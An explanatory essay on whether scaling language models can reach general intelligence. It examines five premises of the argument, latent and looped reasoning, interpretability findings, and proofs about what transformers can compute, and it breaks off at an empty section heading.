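# Can scaling language models reach general intelligence? The premises of the argument and how secure each one is

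## The argument and its premises

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Many of the people who build these models expect that the same general kind of model, with more data and computing power, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Others think the approach will stall and that AGI requires at least one more major discovery. The dispute attracts interest largely because it affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), an essay for people who work on AI safety, argues that if language models are incapable of certain kinds of reasoning and neither size nor added software helps, dangerous AGI is at least one breakthrough away. If nothing fundamental blocks them, it argues,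 forecasts of a few years become much more plausible.

The view that scaling language models can reach general intelligence depends on several separate claims, including that a text-predicting machine can think, that the network can perform the necessary computation, and that training will find the settings that make it do so. Any of these could be false even if the others are true, and the evidence for them comes from fields as different as the philosophy of mind and the economics of data centres.

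### How a language model works

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a fixed stack of layers used in nearly all large language models. In each layer, the computation at each position in the text can use information from earlier positions. The layers transform the vectors using weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The model then outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability.

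One run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one token. The software picks the token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The stack has a fixed height, so a hard token gets no more layers than an easy one, but a model can work around this limit by producing more tokens. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and later passes can use both numbers to reach 1,692. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Reasoning can also happen inside the vectors without appearing as text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

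The context window is the stretch of tokens that a model can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. A model can adapt to what is in the window. For example, it may use an invented code correctly after seeing a few examples. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so the model loses the examples once they drop out of the window.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network works through a very large body of text. At each token, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Reinforcement learning usually comes later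 and works on whole outputs. The model writes an answer, a program or a judge scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on the final result, so training can strengthen lines of reasoning that no person wrote down.

### What "scaling" includes

Read strictly, the claim that scaling will work means that the current recipe, with more data, parameters (weights) and computing power, is enough to reach general intelligence. Read broadly, it means that language models are enough once developers combine them with reinforcement learning, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, some form of memory and modest design changes. The border between the two readings shifts over time because such additions tend to become part of the standard recipe.

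People often argue about one reading using evidence that bears on the other. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) asked whether continued scaling would lead to AIs that automate most cognitive labour, but he wrote of "LLMs++", a label that leaves room for additions to the plain model. A sceptic may doubt that scaling the current setup will be enough, yet think the same network would succeed with a different training objective. Another sceptic may doubt the transformer itself, which still leaves open a language model of another design.

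The forecasts in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* show how much an answer can depend on the choice of reading. They concern ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, with a grand prize for solving 85 percent of them. The essay gave a 10 percent chance that language models entirely on their own would reach that mark before hybrid systems did, and a 60 percent chance that the next generation of models could reach it with the help of the programming language Python and a simple loop. The questions differ slightly, since only the first involves reaching the mark before hybrid systems, and the author revised the estimates later in 2024 after OpenAI's o1-preview did much better at planning problems. Still, given the same evidence, the author was pessimistic on something close to the strict reading and mildly optimistic on the broad one. The essay also notes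 that tools may be too slow for reasoning that needs constant help, because a model has to spend many forward passes describing a call to the tool, wait for the result and then take it in.

Taken far enough, the broad reading is no longer a claim about language models. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Buckner considers language models as components of a larger cognitive architecture, playing some of the roles that inner speech plays in human development and problem-solving. If such a system turned out to be generally intelligent, both supporters of scaling and critics who had said a language model alone would fall short could claim they were right.

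### What would count as general intelligence

General intelligence is no more clearly defined than scaling. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with Astra, the model it released on September 3, 2026. Two weeks later, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions require.

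Under occupational definitions, a system is generally intelligent if it can do the intellectual jobs that people do or, in a demanding version, if it outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The "drop-in remote worker" in the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an essayist on AI progress, is a similar standard with a lower bar. It doesn't matter how the system acquired its skills, so a model that had learned every profession from its training data would qualify. A model that outperformed every programmer and tax lawyer but could not manage a construction project would not meet the demanding version.

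The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. A child does well on this measure, unlike a pocket calculator, regardless of what either can already do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness applies a similar standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire Internet, and should learn much better than people do from far less reading.

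A third approach comes from the psychology of individual differences. It divides human cognition into abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, working memory, the storage of new long-term memories and visual processing, tests a system on each, and compares the results with those of an educated adult. This produces a profile of separate scores, in which a very high score for knowledge does not make up for a lack of memory.

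The definitions give different results for a model that matches experts at most desk work but whose weights never change after release. Under the demanding occupational definition, whether it qualifies depends on how well it does the remaining jobs, especially those that take a person months on the job to master. Under Chollet's criterion, its expertise counts for little because training supplied it at enormous expense, and what matters is how fast it learns something new in its context window. On the psychological profile, it would score high overall but very low on long-term storage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, since the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, so he considers the first large language models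 general even though they were barely articulate, and a calculator narrow despite its superhuman ability.

How much each premise of the scaling argument must establish depends on the definition of general intelligence. A model that cannot learn after release might still pass an occupational test if its training were broad enough, but that limitation would be nearly enough to rule it out under a definition based on learning.

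### Five premises and one sceptic's answers

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), holds a stricter view of general intelligence than any of these. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, he treats it as a property that a system either has or lacks. He models it on Turing-completeness, which a set of rules has if it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In the comments, he explains that a generally intelligent system needs a way to construct arbitrary new abstractions and an algorithm that can plan with any of them.

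Ruthenis doubts that language models have the second part. A model told that a variable with the nonsense name "vulpnftj" equals −1 will solve an equation that contains it. He reads this as filling a slot in a ready-made routine for handling variables, and suspects that everything a language model does is a more abstract version of the same process. In his view, training builds the routines, and the finished model cannot build new ones. He concedes that a large enough stock of routines might in the limit cover every kind of problem, but expects that approach to be prohibitively inefficient. He also concedes that outside tests can hardly settle the question, because a new game that a model plays well may be similar to games it already knows.

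Several readers objected to the all-or-nothing picture. One pointed out that even extremely simple systems can be Turing-complete, so the analogy gives no reason to expect a great leap at the human level. Another noted that computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that combining them with fully general planning methods has not brought corresponding gains. These are good objections to the analogy, but they don't rule out the hypothesis that language models use ready-made routines.

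Another commenter under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* broke the view that language models can reach general intelligence into five assumptions and asked Ruthenis how probable each one was. The first is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking operates on structured, sentence-like mental symbols that combine by rules. The second is that this inner language is close to natural language. The third is that context windows will become long enough to match whatever corresponds to them in humans. The fourth is that some setting of the weights would let transformers or their successors carry out the algorithm of human intelligence, and the fifth is that training will find it.

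He answered with five numbers, each a measure of his confidence in his own verdict. They are easy to misread because three of the verdicts are denials.

| Premise | Ruthenis's verdict | His confidence in the verdict | Implied chance that the premise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that manipulate language can represent human thought | True | About 1 | About 1 |
| The language of thought is close to natural language | False | Over 0.98 | Under 0.02 |
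| A long enough context window will do | False, as a replacement for long-term adaptation | About 1 | About 0 |
| The algorithm is in the search space | True | About 1 | About 1 |
| Current training, or an obvious variation on it, finds the algorithm | False | About 0.7 | About 0.3 |

In his first answer, Ruthenis agrees that language-manipulating rules can represent thought, but only because natural language is expressive enough to describe any computation. He says the same of chains of NAND gates, the simple logic circuits from which engineers can build a whole computer. The language of thought hypothesis, which the commenter named, is a claim about how minds actually work. Someone could reject that hypothesis and still give Ruthenis's answer, so his "about 1" is not an estimate of how likely it is to be true.

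On the second premise, Ruthenis argued that people can think in raw abstractions without an inner monologue, and that doing so is faster. He saw the monologue as a tool for communication, and thought a machine that used it for the thinking itself would need an impractical amount of computation. The commenter replied that some very talkative people claim to think mostly in words, and that a few such people would be enough to make language models a viable path. Ruthenis answered that even in these people, the process that chooses the next word does most of the thinking.

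The two eventually came close to agreeing on where they differed. Both could accept that a stream of abstract thought has some translation into ordinary language, but they hadn't settled how much longer the translation would be. The premise is safe for practical purposes if one step of thought takes three tokens to write out, and useless if it takes a million. Ruthenis knew of no strong evidence that the ratio is small, and took the frequency of human miscommunication as a sign that it is large. Neither of them had a measurement, so 0.98 seems like too much confidence to base on introspection and the experience of being misunderstood. Ruthenis also likened the wordless process to the computation inside a language model's forward pass. If that comparison is right, it gives the other side some support, because a language model doesn't have to do all its thinking in text either.

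In response to the third premise, Ruthenis wrote that a context window corresponds to human working memory and was already larger in 2023. The premise as the commenter worded it may therefore well be true. But he shifted the question to lasting change from experience, which language models lack. To make up for this, a context window would have to hold something like a human lifetime, which he considers computationally intractable. When the commenter suggested add-on memories, Ruthenis replied that acquiring new "instincts" matters more than storing facts, and that he should have written "long-term adaptation" instead of "long-term memory".

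He quickly accepted the fourth premise, reasoning that neural networks can approximate any continuous function and that a chain of thought allows recursion to any depth. He called the fifth his weakest claim. He suspects that current training shapes the networks in the wrong way, and that fine-tuning, small architectural changes and plug-ins will not easily fix this. He therefore disagrees with much of the broad reading as well as the strict one.

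Which of the five premises is least secure depends on what "secure" means. On his figures, the premise about the context window is the least likely to be true, and the one about closeness to natural language is only slightly more likely. He is least certain of his verdict on the premise about training, where he leaves a 30 percent chance that he is wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe the scaling argument should look first at the premise with the lowest probability. Someone choosing what to investigate has more reason to look at training, because a good experiment could change that estimate a lot, while most new results would do little to change the mind of someone already sure about context windows. Multiplying the five figures together is problematic because the premises are neither independent nor all strictly necessary. The figures are also one person's estimates from 2023, before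 the models that owe much of their reasoning skill to reinforcement learning.

### Premises the list leaves out

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to do so in novel situations. Each part of this definition points to an assumption behind the five steps.

Careful thinking requires that the steps combine without a fatal error. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent per step, a task of 15 steps succeeds 46 percent of the time, and a task of 100 steps less than 1 percent of the time. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken suggested that this might explain why language models fail on longer tasks. That would be encouraging, because a small gain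 per step would then greatly improve the success rate. At 99 percent per step, the 15-step task succeeds 86 percent of the time. But the formula ignores a model's ability to notice and correct mistakes. It also ignores mistakes that a model makes consistently, which the same model may not catch however often it rechecks its work.

To think in novel situations, a model must be able to apply what it learned in training to problems unlike those it trained on. According to the 2024 essay, Chollet objects that language models only appear to reason, because they have trained on so many problems that they can match almost any new one to a pattern. This concern is related to whether training finds the algorithm, but distinct from it. Training could produce weights that solve every problem the designers thought to test but fail on the next kind, and for a while nobody would be able to tell those weights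 from the right ones.

The last unstated premise is that enough data and computing power exist and that somebody can afford them. Training might be able to find suitable weights in principle but need more text than people have written or more electricity than anyone can supply. Patel sees reason to expect AIs that automate most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner if scaling continues and brings better and more general performance. If not, he thinks the path becomes far longer. Two of Ruthenis's denials also concern this premise. He claims that thinking in natural language and a context window the length of a life would each cost too much, not that they are impossible, so his near-certainty on both is partly a forecast about the price and efficiency of computation.

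## Can thinking be written out as text?

The language of thought hypothesis is the best-known theory that human thought has the form of a language. If it is true, a written chain of thought seems like a natural way for a machine to think.

### The language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the hypothesis its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On this view, the rules for combining mental symbols make thought compositional, meaning that a thought's parts and their arrangement determine its meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts in different arrangements, so they mean different things. A standard argument for the hypothesis is based on the observation that anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. We should expect this if people build thoughts from reusable parts, but it would be a strange coincidence if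 each thought were an unstructured whole. Reusable parts would also explain how a finite brain can have an unlimited number of different thoughts.

The hypothesis still has defenders, including Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who argued for it in 2023. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, counts them among the more cautious advocates of a role for symbols in the mind. The success of neural networks doesn't refute their view, because a network that works only with numbers may still implement a system of symbols at a higher level of description.

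But the language of thought hypothesis supports the scaling argument less than its name suggests. Fodor's mental symbols are not words of English or any other spoken language, and Rothschild lists him among those who think natural language may contribute rather little to thinking. A mind could think in a perfectly compositional code and still have thoughts that would take pages of English to write down.

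People often conflate three claims when they discuss whether machines can think in text. The first is that text can encode thought at all, which is nearly trivial, since a clerk could write out every step of a computer program on paper. The second, much stronger claim is that the encoding is short enough to be practical. The third is that models should do their thinking in text, which also requires showing that no better medium exists.

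### How long the translation is

The central issue in the exchange between Ruthenis and his commenter was the claim about length. The commenter pictured thinking as a procedure that acts almost entirely on a tape. It reads the items already there, adds the next one, and repeats. A language model generates text in the same way. If every item on the mental tape has a short description in ordinary language, a model could do the same thinking in text that is longer only by a bounded amount.

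Ruthenis replied that wordless thinking works well without such a tape. He thinks a kind of translator turns abstract thought into sentences, which are a compressed version of it. When the commenter asked whether he denied that a translation exists that is longer by only a bounded amount, he didn't commit himself, but objected that an enormous bound is of little use.

The size of the bound matters even more in an ordinary transformer, where every new token can draw on all the earlier ones. A text *c* times as long involves about *c*² times as many of these look-ups, so a text 100 times as long involves about 10,000 times as many.

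Rothschild agrees that language compresses information, but considers this its main advantage for thinking. Thirty seconds of a very low-quality video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, and *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A description in words leaves out most details and keeps the ones people care about, so there are far fewer possible continuations to consider. He argues that this is why only AI systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many domains, while comparable efforts with video had struggled to produce even sensible continuations. In a 2026 note, he adds that the arrival of reasoning models supports his conclusions.

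Rothschild's evidence has another possible explanation. People have recorded their knowledge and arguments in text, so a model that trains on it gets millions of worked examples as well as a compact format. It could learn from those examples and still do its own thinking in vectors. Rothschild's case is therefore stronger for text as training material than as the medium of thought. His main disagreement with Ruthenis is over whether thinking needs the details that words leave out, and the answer probably varies by task. A legal argument loses little when someone writes it down, but a written account of how an oddly shaped sofa might turn through a doorway leaves out much of what a person imagines.

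### Evidence from people

Brain imaging gives Ruthenis some support. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the brain regions for understanding and producing language remained largely inactive while people did reasoning tasks, including deductive inference and algebra. It also cites Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, who argued in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. If the language regions are largely inactive while a person does algebra, the person is probably not doing the algebra in words.

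The scans cannot show how the person learned to do algebra. Buckner describes an old disagreement about this kind of learning between two developmental psychologists, Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. Both had noticed that young children talk to themselves. Piaget took this as a sign that the children had not yet mastered conversation, and thought it led to nothing further. Vygotsky thought that the talk helped children solve problems, and that it gradually became muttering and then silent inner speech, which continues to help adults. A child learning to tie shoelaces has to remember a sequence of movements, watch the right part of the lace and keep the goal in mind, and many cultures teach a rhyme that helps with all three. If Vygotsky was right, language can be important for learning a skill that a person later performs without it.

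Findings about how people think don't settle what a machine can do. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly by a method that no brain uses, and a model that reasoned entirely in English might likewise reach the right conclusions in a way that people don't. The human evidence mainly weakens one reason for optimism, which is that text must be a good medium for thought because people already think in it.

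### Reasoning without writing

If text is a poor medium for thinking, developers can try to avoid it. An ordinary language model uses the last layer's output vector only to choose the next token, and the next forward pass starts from a fixed vector for that token. Later positions can use what each layer computed earlier, but the last layer's output reaches the first layer only as a single token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits. Much of that may be noise or irrelevant detail, but the difference is large enough to make the token look like a bottleneck.

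Hao and colleagues removed the bottleneck with a simple method called Coconut (short for "Chain of Continuous Thought"). Instead of choosing a token, the model takes its last vector as the next input. They call this vector a continuous thought. A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text.

The model first learns from problems with fully written solutions. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and the training procedure penalises errors only in the remaining text. Later stages replace more steps until no written reasoning is left. The procedure favours any continuous thought vector that makes the rest of the solution easier to predict, whether or not it summarises the step it replaced.

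Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their test sets included GSM8k, which consists of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, in which the model must work out which category something belongs to by following made-up rules such as "every yumpus is a rempus". Many of the paths through these rules are dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

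| How the model was trained | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| To write out its steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| To answer at once | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| The stages without continuous thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On school mathematics, Coconut doubled the score of a model that answered immediately and used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning, but it was clearly less accurate than written reasoning. On ProsQA, it was almost 20 points more accurate than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a kind of parallel search. When they made the model switch back to text after one continuous thought, the most probable next step was a category called "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two continuous thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. The model had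 apparently kept several options open, whereas a model reasoning in text has to choose one at each step.

The last row of the table weakens that explanation. A model that went through the same training stages but had no continuous thoughts scored 95.5 on ProsQA, so most of the gain there seems to come from the training schedule. The school mathematics result is better evidence for reasoning in vectors, since removing the continuous thoughts lowered the score from 34.1 to 21.6.

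For the scaling argument, the most important result comes from training without the stages. A model that had to discover useful continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone did no better than one that answered at once. The model needed written solutions during training to learn to reason without writing. CODI, another method for reasoning without writing, also needs written reasoning during training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as training a student model to give the right answer while matching its internal vectors, at certain steps, to those of a teacher that writes out its reasoning.

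Looping is another way for a model to reason without writing out its steps as text. A looped model runs its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it can compute for longer without more weights. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that several research groups have released looped models with between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes the gains from looping in one of them, Ouro, as comparable to those from a chain of thought. It also reports that reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which reward a model for its final answers, have not substantially improved latent reasoners. This is a serious handicap, because much of the reasoning ability of today's best models comes from such training. The paper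 proposes rewarding the sequence of internal states as well as the final answer.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, calculate how far looping could reduce the text a model needs in an idealised case. They construct a looped transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Without loops, imitating a machine that runs for *t* steps and uses *s* cells of memory takes a context window proportional to *s* and a number of tokens proportional to *t* · *s*^(1/*k*), where *k* is a whole number fixed by the design. Running the block *L* times per token reduces both requirements by a factor of *L*, as long as *L* grows no faster than *s*^(1/*k*). With ten loops, 10,000 tokens of reasoning become 1,000. Each token then takes ten runs through the block, so the work is still done, but most of it no longer appears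 as text.

Zhou and Lu prove that suitable weights exist, but they ran no experiments. They choose the weights themselves, assume that the model starts with the right values in its memory, and use tokens that stand for states of the machine rather than words. They also conjecture that such a model would be hard to train by next-token prediction, because the text would show only every *L*th step and give no guidance about the steps in between. The Coconut experiments suggest that this worry is justified.

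### Words inside the network

The vectors in existing models may be partly organised around words, although much of the debate treats text and vectors as alternatives. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, for internal states that the model is ready to put into words.

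Their method starts with a small change to the vector at one layer and measures how much it changes the final layer's vector, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix for each layer ℓ:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. Combining the expression above with the matrix that normally turns final vectors into token scores links every token in the vocabulary to a direction in the layer's vector space. Moving a vector in the "spider" direction makes the model, on average over many contexts, more likely to say "spider" at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they use "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that a small number of these directions can account for.

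The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The answer changed to match the swap 54 percent of the time in the small model Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

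The same concept could also be present in a wordless form that works just as well. To check, the researchers used a separate method to estimate the model's full representation of each unspoken concept, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in the representation, but exchanging it alone changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Exchanging the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. For this kind of question, then, the answer depends mostly on the part of the representation closest to words.

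Much of the model's other processing bypasses the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space contents reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

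The study also provides a rough measurement, which the dispute about length had lacked. Gurnee and colleagues typically found about 25 of the word directions active at once at a given layer and position, and several of them may together express one idea. If these directions carry the deliberate part of the reasoning, writing out a moment of it might take a few dozen words, far fewer than a million. This estimate is for a model that learned from text, though, so it is weak evidence about people.

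There is also some evidence for reusable parts. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. But the language of thought hypothesis also requires the parts to be arranged, and the lens gives only a list. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a grammar they cannot see.

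The lens also has only one direction per token, so it can miss a concept that has no single-token name. A larger test tried the kind of exchange used for France on countries, months, animals and number words. The intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The exchange worked poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't pick up. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that words have a special status because a language model takes in mostly text and can act only by producing tokens. They predict that models which also generate images could develop a visual counterpart.

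### How much the scaling argument needs this premise

Even the strict reading allows some thinking to happen without text, because current language models already compute without words within each forward pass and use text between passes. Text has to carry only what later passes need when a chain of reasoning is too long for a single pass, and it has to do so at a manageable length. This seems likely to work for much desk work, because colleagues already hand projects to one another in documents, code and equations. It is less clear for skills that people learn through practice and can't explain, such as judging by eye whether a structure will hold. The strict reading is therefore more secure if general intelligence means competence at office jobs than if it means everything a person can do.

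The broad reading hardly needs the premise if continuous thoughts and loops count as modest design changes. If text can't express all of a model's thinking, the model can pass vectors to itself instead. Ruthenis's estimate of under 2 percent for the closeness of thought to natural language would then matter little, even if he is right. The difficulty would be in training instead. Coconut and CODI still learn latent reasoning from written solutions, and nobody knows whether it can be learned at the scale of the leading models in fields with few written solutions.

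## What a transformer can compute

Whether a model reasons in text or in vectors, some setting of its weights must be able to carry out the computation that the reasoning requires. Researchers study a network's expressive capacity, the set of functions it could compute under some setting of its weights, mainly through mathematical proofs. These proofs suggest that a transformer that must answer immediately cannot keep track of five shuffled cups through a long game. They also show that a transformer can run any computer program if there is no limit on how much it can write before answering.

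### The limit on a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model with 80 layers applies 80 layers in sequence whether its input is ten tokens long or 100,000. A longer input only adds positions, which the model processes in parallel.

Theorists make this precise by comparing the network to a Boolean circuit, in which simple gates turn a string of input bits into an answer. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve it with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Constant depth means the longest path from an input to the output does not get longer as the input grows. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and it may read the whole input at once. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that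 a very large team could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Many familiar tasks are in TC⁰, including sorting a list and multiplying long numbers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers with logarithmic precision fall inside TC⁰ if they answer without a chain of thought. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits the model uses for each internal number grows in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, and 20 bits are just enough to give every position its own number. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), describes how such proofs build a small circuit for each piece of arithmetic in a layer and join the circuits together. Attention, the step in which a position draws on others, requires an average over many positions, which the circuits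 compute using majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is too. More exact arithmetic doesn't lift this limit, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

The limit results from a deliberate choice to have transformers process all positions at the same time, which makes them efficient to train on huge amounts of text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any network built for training at massive scale will probably face similar limits.

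### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 5. The order changes as follows:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

Anyone who writes down the order after each swap can keep track indefinitely, because each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap. A language model can do the same with a chain of thought, and each forward pass has the same small task however many swaps came before.

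A model that must answer at once receives all *n* swaps together and has a fixed number of layers. It can save time by combining neighbouring swaps. Each pair of swaps becomes one rearrangement, each pair of those rearrangements becomes another, and so on. This reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in about ten rounds and a million swaps in about 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with *n*, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve in this way, using two-input gates and a depth proportional to log *n*. It includes everything in TC⁰.

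There might be a cleverer method that needs only constant depth, but it would also give a constant-depth solution to every other problem in NC¹. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, tracking the rearrangements of five or more objects is NC¹-complete, which means that every other problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) traces the result to work by David Barrington in the 1980s. Restricting the game to swaps doesn't make it easier, because any rearrangement of five cups breaks down into at most four swaps. A constant-depth solution for the cups would therefore make the two classes equal. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so such a solution is impossible only if they do. The result also depends on there being at least five cups, because the rearrangements of four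 have a simpler algebraic structure that permits a constant-depth shortcut.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a close relative of the cup game. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote down the running result were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written results with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about what guessing would give (1.7 percent). Among models trained to work without a chain, those with two layers could follow about 8 moves before losing track, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110.

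Other network designs may ease the tradeoff. State-space models carry a running summary through the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a small extension in which the input controls how the summary changes. With this extension, a single layer learned to combine permutations while remaining about as parallel as other state-space models. The paper leaves open whether the extension is practical for large language models.

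### How much a chain of thought adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. The table combines their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. All of these results describe what a transformer can compute with the best possible weights.

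| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything a Turing machine can solve in about *n* steps, including the cups, and nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
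| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The two sources differ on the second row. Merrill and Sabharwal show only that a transformer with a logarithmic chain stays within the problems solvable with logarithmic working memory, a class that may be larger than TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter limit of TC⁰, which a short argument supports. An input of a million tokens allows a chain of about 20 tokens. With two possible symbols per token, there are only about a million possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. A larger vocabulary or a longer input raises the number of candidates only polynomially. Such a short chain therefore doesn't let the model do anything fundamentally new. This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's remark that they had found no concrete reasoning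 problem for which logarithmically many steps would help.

The fourth row covers most of what computer scientists regard as feasible computation, such as finding a route through a network or solving a system of linear equations. But a polynomial number of steps can be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result by comparing chains with circuits, proving that *T* steps are enough for any problem that a circuit of size *T* can solve. One can picture the model writing the value of one gate at each step.

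*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that transformers can always solve more problems if they are given sufficiently longer chains of thought. For any reasonable chain length *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with about *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) tokens but not with *r*(*n*). For example, a transformer can solve some problem with about *n*^1.01 tokens that no transformer can solve with *n*, whatever its weights. Unlike the limit on the cup game, this result doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. The proof combines the classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time with known ways for transformers and computers to simulate each other. It guarantees that problems needing longer chains exist, but not that any of them matter in practice.

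### Imitating a computer

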